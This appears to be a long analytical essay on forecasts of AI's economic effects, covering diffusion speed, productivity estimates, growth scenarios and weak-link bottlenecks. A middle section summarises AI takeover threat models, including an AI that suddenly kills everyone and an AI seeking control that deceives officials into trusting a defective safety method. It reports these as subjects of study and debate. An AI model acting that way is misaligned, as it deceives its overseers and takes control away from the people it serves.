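This case depends on people remaining useful as checkers of AI's work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces, helped by regulation, to keep people in control, because badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be profitable. But that incentive weakens as AI improves. If an AI made fewer mistakes than the managers supervising it, a company would have a commercial reason to remove the managers, and only law or custom would keep them there. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*,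 takes Narayanan to be describing a future in which chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. People would then have control in name, but it is hard to see what they would contribute.

### What the word "normal" commits them to

The same post objects to the name. So does the political scientist Yascha Mounk in a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. Mounk accepts that change will take decades but thinks something on the scale of electricity is still "pretty abnormal".

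Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, largely accept the criticism of the word "normal". They say they never meant that AI would be mundane or predictable, and note that the harm some people suffered from flattering chatbots surprised most observers. They write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it wouldn't have signalled their opposition to the belief that AI is an exception to history. Some readers have described the thesis as milder than it is. The British magazine Prospect explains it by saying that electricity and the internet required no thorough overhaul of laws, economies or politics, but Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of past technologies includes new labour laws, harsh factory conditions and the rise of socialism.

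The guide also restates the thesis as the claim that a long chain of causes connects more capable AI to any effect on society. Benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it, so people can intervene at many points. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a very weak claim and say many readers find it almost tautological.

Almost everyone agrees that AI must be used before it can raise output. Someone who expects explosive growth can accept every step between invention and higher output, but think the steps will be quick. The two sides disagree about whether the process will take decades, which depends on the particular obstacles and on how closely AI resembles electricity. Even this disagreement is not always large. Erdil and Besiroglu think it implausible that automation would take more than 30 to 40 years, which is about how long factories took to adopt electricity.

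The thesis is about deployment, so the pace of progress in the laboratory neither refutes nor confirms it. Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to that position as AI has improved. Their *At a glance* lists an essay from June 2026, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. In May, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In a response with three colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't reported checking whether the agents had copied existing code. But they accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help.

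In his July talk, Narayanan said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI that repeatedly builds better AI. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In May 2025, he and Kapoor had already written that they could be wrong about self-improvement, and that it might have some sudden effects even if AI still spread slowly through the economy.

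They make an exception for misuse. Replying to Thompson in May 2026, they acknowledged that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before doing damage. Their argument that the economy will change slowly therefore doesn't show that harm would also come slowly. They rely instead on society's ability to strengthen its defences.

### Whether AI could spread faster than electricity

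People can use AI through devices and connections they already have. Electrification, by contrast, meant rebuilding factories, and owners whose steam-powered buildings still worked had good reason to wait. Manufacturers spent some of the 40 years replacing buildings and some learning what to do with electricity. Only the delay from learning clearly applies to AI, at least for office work.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a product can be available to everyone and still be little used. They discuss an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. But computers were expensive, and most people used AI only occasionally. Workers used it for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by between 0.125% and 0.875%. These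 figures imply that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. At that rate, using it for half of all working hours would raise productivity by about 12.5%. Low use in 2024 doesn't show how fast use would grow, since a technology about to spread quickly would also have begun with occasional users.

A more serious challenge to the comparison is that AI can help with its own adoption. It can write the software that connects it to a company's old systems, interview employees about how they do their work, draft the training and propose a new way of organising the office. Work like this slowed the spread of earlier technologies such as electricity, which couldn't redesign the factories that used it.

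Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in the guide. They argue that many limits on AI are external to it, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. A regulator still has to approve a medical device, and a drug trial still takes as long as the patients take to respond. But this argument doesn't cover cases where AI itself does the work of adoption. Suppose a reorganisation would take 30 years, with half the time spent on work that AI could do ten times faster and half on waiting for people and institutions. With AI, it would take 16.5 years. If waiting made up only a fifth of the original time, it would take 8.4 years. Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate that share, and it can't be worked out from the history of electricity. The estimate of "decades" holds if the share is large, but could be several times too long if it is small.

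AI might transform the economy even if existing firms don't adapt. New firms, with no old habits to unlearn, could start with a handful of people, use AI for everything else, and take the slow firms' customers. But they would face the same laws, and they would have to learn by trial and error how such a company should work, as the builders of electric factories did. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of self-driving car companies also suggests that moving fast can backfire. Waymo, which reportedly had a cautious safety culture, became the leader. Cruise moved more aggressively and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains these outcomes.

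Car crashes are easy to see, but in some industries harm is hard to trace to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is social media, where competition from TikTok pushed rivals towards feeds run by recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to act. Science is another exception to cautious adoption. The number of papers using AI quadrupled across 20 fields between 2012 and 2022, and Narayanan and Kapoor explain that researchers can adopt a tool long before anyone has checked the quality of its output. AI-run companies could therefore spread quickly through advertising or entertainment many years before anyone allowed one to run a hospital.

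## The case for faster growth without an explosion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades but don't estimate a growth rate. Several economists do, and their estimates range from a barely visible increase in growth to more than double today's rate. The lowest well-known estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics.

### Acemoglu's calculation

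Acemoglu calculates how much cheaper AI could make the things people already do. If a firm spends 10% of its budget on bookkeeping and AI makes bookkeeping 30% cheaper, the firm saves 3% of its budget. Hulten's theorem allows a similar calculation for a whole economy when the changes are small. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is roughly the share of spending on the affected tasks multiplied by the average saving on them.

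The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs to his 2024 estimate. AI can affect tasks worth 20% of GDP, and firms find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those. Where they use it, labour costs fall by 27%. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the value of the work, so the gain is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066.

TFP would therefore be at most 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP would rise more, because firms would also invest in extra equipment. Acemoglu puts that rise at about 1.5% over the decade, according to BusinessToday's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*.

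The result is small mainly because AI takes over less than 5% of work (0.20 × 0.23). AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* explains Acemoglu's reasoning, which resembles Narayanan's. AI quickly learns easy tasks, where anyone can check the output, but on hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers, it can only imitate the average person. Workers who lose easy tasks move to hard ones, where AI helps them little.

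This method works for modest changes but can't rule out enormous ones. If AI did every task in the economy for free, the formula with Acemoglu's labour share would still give a gain of only 53.5%, or 4.4% a year for ten years, when the true gain would be far larger. His estimate is low because he expects AI to do little within ten years, and anyone who expects it to do most work needs a different model.

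### Other inputs to the same formula

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a gain ten times as large. They assumed that AI affects 60% of GDP, that firms profitably use it for half of that, that it saves 40% of the cost, and that labour's share is 57%. Multiplying these gives 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. Their estimate of how much work AI can affect makes the most difference, and would by itself raise Acemoglu's result from 0.66% to 2%.

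About 62% of American workers have managerial, professional, sales or office jobs, according to Korinek and colleagues. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of affected work, 60%, therefore amounts to nearly all the work in such jobs, and Acemoglu's, 20%, to about a third of it. Acemoglu's estimate now looks low. Korinek and colleagues estimate from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude that AI was already in significant use for 14% of all work by late 2025, and they consider this conservative. But they also estimate that people did only about 10% of the work within those tasks with AI in mid-2026, well below Acemoglu's 23% and Aghion and Bunel's 50%.

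Acemoglu stood by his forecast in a 2026 essay. Inc. Russia reports that he expects AI to be able to automate the simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of American work by the end of the 2020s, and firms to automate a quarter of that work within ten years. He bases the second figure on how electricity and computers spread, and he calls the overall estimate "no more than a guesstimate". He accepts that AI models have improved faster than he expected but sees few applications that firms can easily adopt. He gives the example of speech recognition, which he has used since 1997. A recent version was advertised as 99% accurate, but the remaining errors can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every email.

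He also says that the forecast is holding so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, likewise finds that AI's effect on overall productivity still appears small. But much higher forecasts would also fit the data so far. The three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, one of which ends in 15% growth, differ by only a few tenths of a percent of GDP before mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.

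In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu calls AI "potentially very important and transformative" and wants democratic institutions to decide its direction. In October he warned that unemployment could triple within ten years if governments do nothing, according to Watson's *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen*. That is hard to reconcile with his main estimate. If AI replaced 5% of work and every displaced worker stayed unemployed, US unemployment would rise from 4% to about 9%, while tripling would bring it to 12%. He seems to be warning of a worse case than the one he thinks likely.

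Some arguments for modest effects imply quite fast growth. In *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026), an Oxford researcher calls predictions of 10–15% growth an illusion, because AI can do little for care, construction or hospitality. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by "only" 20%. If this took ten years, it would add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, nearly doubling the recent US rate. The 20% figure holds only if people would buy twice as much law and banking. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, some workers would leave those industries for others, and the total gain would be about 13%.

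Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics told Mounk, in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI is probably as big a revolution as the industrial one. He expects growth to accelerate, but not to the rates many people in Silicon Valley predict, because a new cancer drug, for example, would still need years of trials and approvals. According to Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, weak links like this are also why Jones and Tonetti's simulations show output only about 4% higher by 2040.

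### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek, Jones and their co-authors start from the same kind of calculation as Acemoglu, then add investment, research and the time displaced workers need to find new jobs. Their September 2026 paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI and whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted growth of 10–15%. They say the views are their own. They also say their three scenarios for the United States in 2030 are not predictions, and they attach no probabilities to them.

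| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
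| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the substantial scenario, people use AI for 12% of all work (0.30 × 0.40). A productivity gain of 57% enters the formula as its natural logarithm, 0.45, and labour's share of income is 60%. The gain in TFP is therefore about

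0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or 3%. GDP rises by 8.3% because automated tasks need machines, and the economy ends up with 14% more capital than it would have had without AI.

In the modest scenario, TFP is 0.7% higher after six years, close to the 0.66% gain Acemoglu forecasts after ten. Each of the first three assumptions is about two and a half to three times as large in the extreme scenario. Multiplied together, they make the effect 20 times as large, so people who disagree only moderately about each input can reach very different growth forecasts.

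The starting share of work done with AI comes from US Census Bureau surveys of firms, and the starting productivity gains come from workplace trials and firms at the forefront of AI use. The values for 2030 are assumptions. In the extreme scenario, the share of all human work done with AI rises from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years. By comparison, electricity reached only about half of factories and homes in its first 40 years.

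Unemployment in the model depends on how easily cognitive workers can move into jobs such as nursing or electrical work, and on how quickly pay adjusts. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job move between cognitive work and other occupations. The extreme scenario makes such moves much harder and assumes that pay in cognitive jobs closes half the gap to its new market level each year. If pay adjusted immediately, overall unemployment would be only 3.1%, but cognitive workers would earn 42% less than without AI. The high unemployment therefore results partly from the assumption that employers cut jobs before pay.

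Besides robotics, Korinek and colleagues leave out several things that could change the results in either direction. In their model, layoffs cannot reduce spending and so cause further layoffs, and there are no financial crashes or catastrophes caused by AI. The model also omits government responses, the extra demand from building data centres, and some of the ways research could speed up automation.

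Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports criticisms from economists who read a draft, including Acemoglu and Moll. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

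### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas doubt that the explosion they see in AI capabilities will soon produce double-digit growth. Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind as well as a professor at the University of Chicago, so this is not a dispute between economists and AI companies. The two grant that even a growth model from an undergraduate course can produce such growth with innocuous-looking numbers once capital replaces labour. But they argue that such models make five assumptions which must all hold, and probably won't:

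1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research.

It matters whether all five are necessary. If each had an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be about 3%. If only a particular three were necessary, the chance that those three held would be 12.5%.

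AI could make growth much faster without automating the whole economy, but it would have to automate work quickly. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15.4% with AI involved in 30% of human work, none of it physical. Potlogea and Ho found that growth could exceed 20% at a similar level of automation. Both models treat tasks as poor substitutes for one another, with elasticities of 0.5 and about 0.6, so both account for the way unautomated tasks hold back output. If the 32% gain in the extreme scenario took 20 years to arrive, however, it would add only 1.4 percentage points a year to growth. Fast growth also couldn't last long without physical automation, because AI would run out of office work to take over.

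How people divide their spending limits GDP growth, which is an average of growth in everything they buy, weighted by how much they spend on each thing. Suppose that output of automated goods grows by 50% a year and everything else by 2%. Total growth reaches 10% only if automated goods make up at least 17% of spending, or 44% if their output grows by 20% a year. As they become cheaper, their share is likely to fall, as it did for lighting. Moll and Imas mention several things people might spend the money on instead, including scarce physical inputs, jobs too messy to automate and "relational" goods. Imas, interviewed by Patel in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, defines relational goods as those whose value depends partly on a human being involved. Every model of double-digit growth has to assume that automated goods keep a large enough share of spending, though that share could be less than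 half if their output grew fast enough.

The assumption about buyers responds to an old worry that workers are also customers, so if firms stop paying them, there may be nobody to sell to. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, traces this worry to Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford. But income that workers lose goes to someone else. In the extreme scenario, where workers as a group gain nothing, capital income is 81% higher than it would be without AI. Firms still have buyers if the owners of capital spend that money or invest it in more machines. Demand could fall if the owners hold on to it, and the model doesn't allow for that.

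How much AI raises GDP depends heavily on investment. By 2030, the extreme scenario needs 56% more capital than an economy without AI. When Korinek and colleagues make the supply of capital much less responsive to higher returns, the economy has only 34% more capital, and the GDP gain falls from 32% to 21%.

Cyber incidents would have to wipe out nearly 5% of a year's output, or about $2 trillion at the GDP Anthropic gives for 2030, to pull growth in the extreme scenario below 10% by direct damage alone. Holding growth below 10% the next year would take further losses on top of those, because damage that stayed at the same level would no longer reduce growth. Stolen savings or ruined equipment wouldn't count directly, since GDP measures production. A more plausible danger is that a few serious attacks would make firms afraid to connect AI to their systems, which would slow automation.

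A few years of very fast growth wouldn't require explosive progress across all of technology. In the extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, because new research takes decades to have its full effect. Growth comes almost entirely from putting AI to work. But Anthropic says this scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Korinek and colleagues assume the better AI this would produce, without modeling the process. So fast growth may well require AI companies to automate their own research, even if research in medicine or materials hardly speeds up. Keeping growth above 10% for decades would be harder, since machines would have to pay for themselves very quickly or keep getting better.

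A short burst of double-digit growth therefore needs less than Moll and Imas's full list: very fast adoption, enough spending on what AI produces, and a great deal of investment. These conditions are still demanding, and the extreme scenario's three and a half years would be a very short time in which to meet them. Moll and Imas have a strong case against expecting such growth soon, but the number of assumptions they list makes it look stronger than it is.

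They also point out that even Anthropic's model produces double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so this shows how much would have to change for growth to get that high, but not how likely that change is. Moll has backed his view with money, betting that US growth will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

Moll and Imas's own baseline of 4–5% annual growth is high. The US economy grew by 4.7% in 1999, its fastest year of the dot-com boom, and they suggest about that rate for 10 to 15 years. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that the figure is not a forecast.

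## The case that the world could change completely while growth figures look ordinary

Acemoglu, Moll and Imas, and the researchers at Epoch AI disagree widely about growth, but they all focus on forecasting it. Some people who worry about AI catastrophes think that focus is wrong. They expect AI to determine who controls the future, and they think this could happen in a year when world output grows by an unremarkable 3%.

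### Whether a boom would come first

In a 2021 debate with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky said he expected world output to keep growing by about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He doubted there would be a boom before then, because so much of the economy depends on official permission. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add little to output. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change for much the same reason, but an AI able to overpower people would not have to wait for regulators to approve what it did.

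Yudkowsky also expects some abilities to arrive suddenly. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build nuclear plants, an ability evolution never selected for. If AI made a similar jump, a company could have a system capable of defeating humanity before its earlier, modestly useful product had time to change the economy.

Christiano replied that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the economy. He thinks chimpanzees are a poor guide because evolution didn't select them for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make AI useful at every stage. His test, quoted by the research group AI Impacts, is that world output should double within some four-year period (averaging 19% growth a year) before it first doubles within a single year (100%). He likewise expects a doubling in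 eight years (9% a year) before a doubling in two (41%).

A worked example in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supports this order. Suppose AI can replace people at everything, so total output is what people produce plus what AI produces, and AI's output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. If people's output stays the same, total output grows by 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the four years before that, which almost doubles it. Any ordinary growth in people's output would complete the doubling.

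Even in this example, growth looks normal until about three years before the one-year doubling. If AI's output grew tenfold every year, there would be even less warning. The one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people, after growth of 1% and 11% in the previous two years. Christiano's order of events therefore depends on AI's output growing no faster than about threefold a year. Christiano himself gave a 30% chance to a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, and 10–20% to a world like Yudkowsky's.

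The two had trouble finding a nearer-term question to bet on, but eventually gave odds on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached that standard in summer 2025, each solving five of the six problems. This favours Yudkowsky only modestly, since he had thought the result about twice as likely as Christiano had. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The bet was also about capability, and Christiano had said that AI might win gold well before it had a massive economic effect.

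### Losing control before growth speeds up

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, makes a more cautious argument than Yudkowsky's. He thinks the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. Better AI could cause both that loss and faster growth, but the two may require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time.

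AI has to be cheaper than workers to replace them across the economy, but a single AI might become the power behind a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Faster growth also requires new products, factories and robots, but an AI that wanted control might only have to neutralise its opponents, perhaps by persuading officials that a defective safety method had worked. Governments in a cold war might keep their best AI off the market, so that it changed the balance of power without raising output.

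Kokotajlo lists nine such possibilities without assigning them probabilities. He says the arguments aren't conclusive and that the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up. The list shows that the two dates could differ, but it is weaker support for his view that loss of control will probably come first.

His historical precedent is the European conquests. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world growth only really picked up around 1850. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because world growth was slow in every century before then, so every earlier empire also rose without a boom.

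Christiano objected to the precedent too. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to speed up first. Christiano argued that AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could deploy each generation widely before a much better one arrived. Another commenter pointed to research suggesting that major technologies can lower output at first, while firms pay for the changeover.

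The three men would expect different things in the years just before a transition:

| | World output | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Doubles within four years before it first doubles within one | AI earns large sums in many industries and attracts trillions of dollars of investment |
| Kokotajlo | Probably grows at about its usual rate | Possibly widespread alarm, profitable but weaker AI and faster research |
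| Yudkowsky | Grows by about 5% a year | Impressive prototypes that regulation keeps from changing much of the economy |

Several years of growth above 9% would support Christiano's view. Ordinary growth is harder to interpret, because Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo expect it before a catastrophe, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it because AI will take decades to spread. Recently AI has produced famous proofs while economic growth has stayed average, which fits all of these views. Kokotajlo suggests watching other things, such as whether smaller AI failures give warning, how worried people are, and whether a few projects or many have the most capable AI. These are closer to what he cares about than GDP is, but much harder to measure.

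### Economies that no longer need people

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. Firms have to pay people because they need workers. Governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep them reasonably content.

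If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, each firm and government would have a reason to use it, whether or not anyone wanted the overall result. Governments would collect less tax from wages, strikes would lose their force, and rulers would not need soldiers' loyalty. These losses could also reinforce one another. For instance, companies that no longer depended on workers could use their profits to influence laws, and the new laws could give people even less say.

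Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that wages might stop being a reliable way to share out what an economy produces, and that more goods could come with less agency, trust and health. Output could rise throughout these changes. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) think the pursuit of growth itself increases the risks, because competition and profit push developers to put speed ahead of safety (*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*).

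The main reply is that people would still own the machines and vote. Shareholders don't have to work for a company to benefit from it, and democracies look after pensioners who do little paid work. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, they could also warn people about losing influence and help them resist.

That is a good reply as long as courts and governments keep enforcing property and voting rights. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that they would, because the people who run and fund those institutions would no longer be indispensable. Many people also own very little capital. Oil states offer a rough comparison, since a government funded by oil needs less from its citizens. Some became autocracies or stayed autocratic, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that the strength of institutions beforehand may matter a great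 deal. Speed may matter too, because voters have more chance to respond to a slow loss of influence than to a quick one.

### Why harm could come sooner than growth

Stopping a system is often easier than improving it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) expects weak links to delay the large gains from AI until the vast majority of those links have been automated. But he thinks the same weak links may bring the risks sooner, because damage to one of them can do great harm. Someone could misuse an AI with superhuman programming ability to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if AI still couldn't help with most other work.

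If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in what gets done in a tenth of all tasks would raise total output by 11%, while a cut to a hundredth in the same tasks would lower it by 91%. The loss would last only until people repaired the damage or found a way around it, so the outcome depends heavily on how quickly they could do so.

AI has already exposed a possible weak link of this kind. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) says that each company, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Banks, shops and governments rely on cryptography to keep data secret and to confirm who is sending it. The companies wrote that they had told the US government first, that they were withholding their methods, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate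 threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms. Britain's cybersecurity agency also sees no immediate threat, but it has confirmed that the findings are valid and concern algorithms now in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026).

Although no other firms had to adopt AI for the weaknesses to be found, many separate organisations must replace the cryptography in their systems to fix them. According to the joint statement, newer American standards are unaffected, and both companies have brought forward their own switch to them, but only to the first half of 2027. Slow diffusion would in this case leave people exposed for longer, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to give society time to adapt.

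Defenders had the advantage this time because Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the government and replacement standards already existed. A criminal or a hostile state with similar AI would have kept the findings secret. If an attack followed, it would show up in GDP as a loss, so anyone waiting for faster growth as a sign of powerful AI would get no warning.

### What GDP leaves out

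AI could also make people's lives much better without raising measured growth much. GDP largely misses free services and household uses, but economists can estimate their value by offering people money to give them up and checking that they do. The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) describes GDP-B, a measure by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors that includes the benefits of goods people value highly but get for little or nothing.

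GDP can also miss improvements in quality. It includes spending on AI, but US computing capacity for AI has grown by more than 200% a year, faster than the spending, according to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026). The computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has also been falling by about two-thirds a year. Together, these figures imply that effective capacity grows at least ninefold a year (the post's estimate is more than twentyfold). How much of this GDP should count is unclear, because nine times the capacity may not bring nine times the benefit. In *Making AI Count* (2025), Coyle and Poquiz expect signs of a transformation to be hard to see in current statistics.

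A new product can lower GDP growth while making people better off. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, imagine an economy that produces only food, with productivity rising by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, where productivity rises by only 1% a year. As people get enough food, they spend more of their income on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. Without string quartets, growth would have stayed at 5%, but people would have had only more food to buy.

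GDP also leaves out the value of longer lives. Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died at 58 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. GDP counts the $10 but not the extra years of life. Trammell and Jones therefore propose to measure progress by how much people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, the "value of a statistical life" is $10 million.

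This value can rise because life has become better or because richer people care less about each dollar. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to separate the two. If savings earn 4.7% a year and impatience leads people to discount the future by 1%, their willingness to save only that much implies that an extra dollar is becoming about 3.7% less valuable to them each year. The growth of lifetime wellbeing is then

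growth in the value of a statistical life + impatience − interest rate.

In Trammell and Jones's March 2026 figures for the United States since 1940, this comes to 6.0 + 1 − 4.7, or 2.3% a year, which makes lifetime wellbeing nearly seven times its 1940 level. Another version of the calculation gives a fivefold rise. The standard method, as Trammell describes it in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, is to assume how consumption translates into wellbeing and then measure consumption. That method gives only about a doubling.

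Trammell and Jones suggest that their measure might pick up benefits of AI that GDP misses, but it is very sensitive to the interest rate. If the right rate were four percentage points above that on US Treasury bills, the measure would show wellbeing falling by more than half since 1940. Even in the March figures, all the gain came before 1980. Wellbeing then fell by 0.5% a year until 2024, a period that brought personal computers, the internet and smartphones. The value people put on staying alive can also change for reasons that have little to do with how good their lives are. In a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, Trammell and Jones point out that people may have become more averse to death because fewer believe in heaven.

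## Whether the tasks AI cannot do would hold back everything else

Economists who doubt that AI will soon cause explosive growth often point to weak links, the tasks essential to production. If installing a hospital's pipes and washing its patients still required people, the supply of plumbers and nurses would limit the number of hospitals, however well AI did everything else.

People can believe that the tasks AI cannot do would hold back everything else and still expect a great deal of AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it may well speed up growth. But he notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, and nobody has become 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer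 can invert it almost instantly.

### From a rubber seal to a formula

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. A rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape. Better engines or computers would not have helped. The economist Michael Kremer later named a theory of production after the O-ring. Jones's more recent examples of weak links are the supply chains that failed during the Covid pandemic and the machines chipmakers depend on from the Dutch company ASML.

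Most production is more forgiving than a rocket. A restaurant that is short of waiters can ask customers to order at the counter. Economists describe how forgiving it is with a production function, a formula that gives total output *Y* from the amount done of each task, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on:

*Y* = [*α*₁*Y*₁^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + *α*₂*Y*₂^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + …]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)).

Each *α* is the importance of a task, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With an elasticity close to zero, the scarcest task sets the limit, as it did for Challenger. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes much simpler:

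*Y* = 1 ÷ (*α*₁/*Y*₁ + *α*₂/*Y*₂ + …).

This is also the formula for average speed on a journey. Each *α* is then the length of one leg as a share of the whole distance, each *Y*ᵢ is the speed on that leg, and the sum in brackets is the total travel time. If one leg takes up half the travel time, even making it instantaneous would only double the average speed. A task's share of all spending corresponds to a leg's share of the travel time.

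Suppose that AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and that these tasks now account for a share *s* of spending. If everyone else carries on as before, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). If the workers whose tasks became free move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *s*) times as many workers. Output then rises by that factor a second time, or (1/(1 − *s*))² in total. (This treats workers as the only input.)

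| Share of spending on tasks that become free | Output if other inputs stay put (today = 1) | Output if the freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so the first row shows what free and unlimited software would be worth. Jones uses this example and concludes that such software would make the country just 2% richer. The calculation counts only the tasks that software already does. If better software also took over other tasks, *s* would have to include those too.

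Almost all the gain comes as the share of spending that is free nears 100%. If other inputs stay where they are, making the first half of all spending free adds as much output as the economy produces today, while going from 98% to 99% adds 50 times that much. Erdil and Besiroglu found a hundredfold rise in output for the case in the 90% row with workers moving.

Automating everything would be different in kind from automating 99%. With 99% automated, output still depends on the people who do the last 1%. Output makes an enormous one-off rise as workers move into those tasks, but once everyone has moved, it can grow only if the number of workers rises or they get better at their work, so growth slows again. With 100% automated, output depends only on machines, and the economy can use its output to build more of them.

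In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process more than 200 years old. They argued that bottlenecks might hold back its effect on growth, but that growth could still explode if AI fully automated both production and research. Their model took the pace of automation as given, so it couldn't show how long any of this might take.

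### What automation has done since 1950

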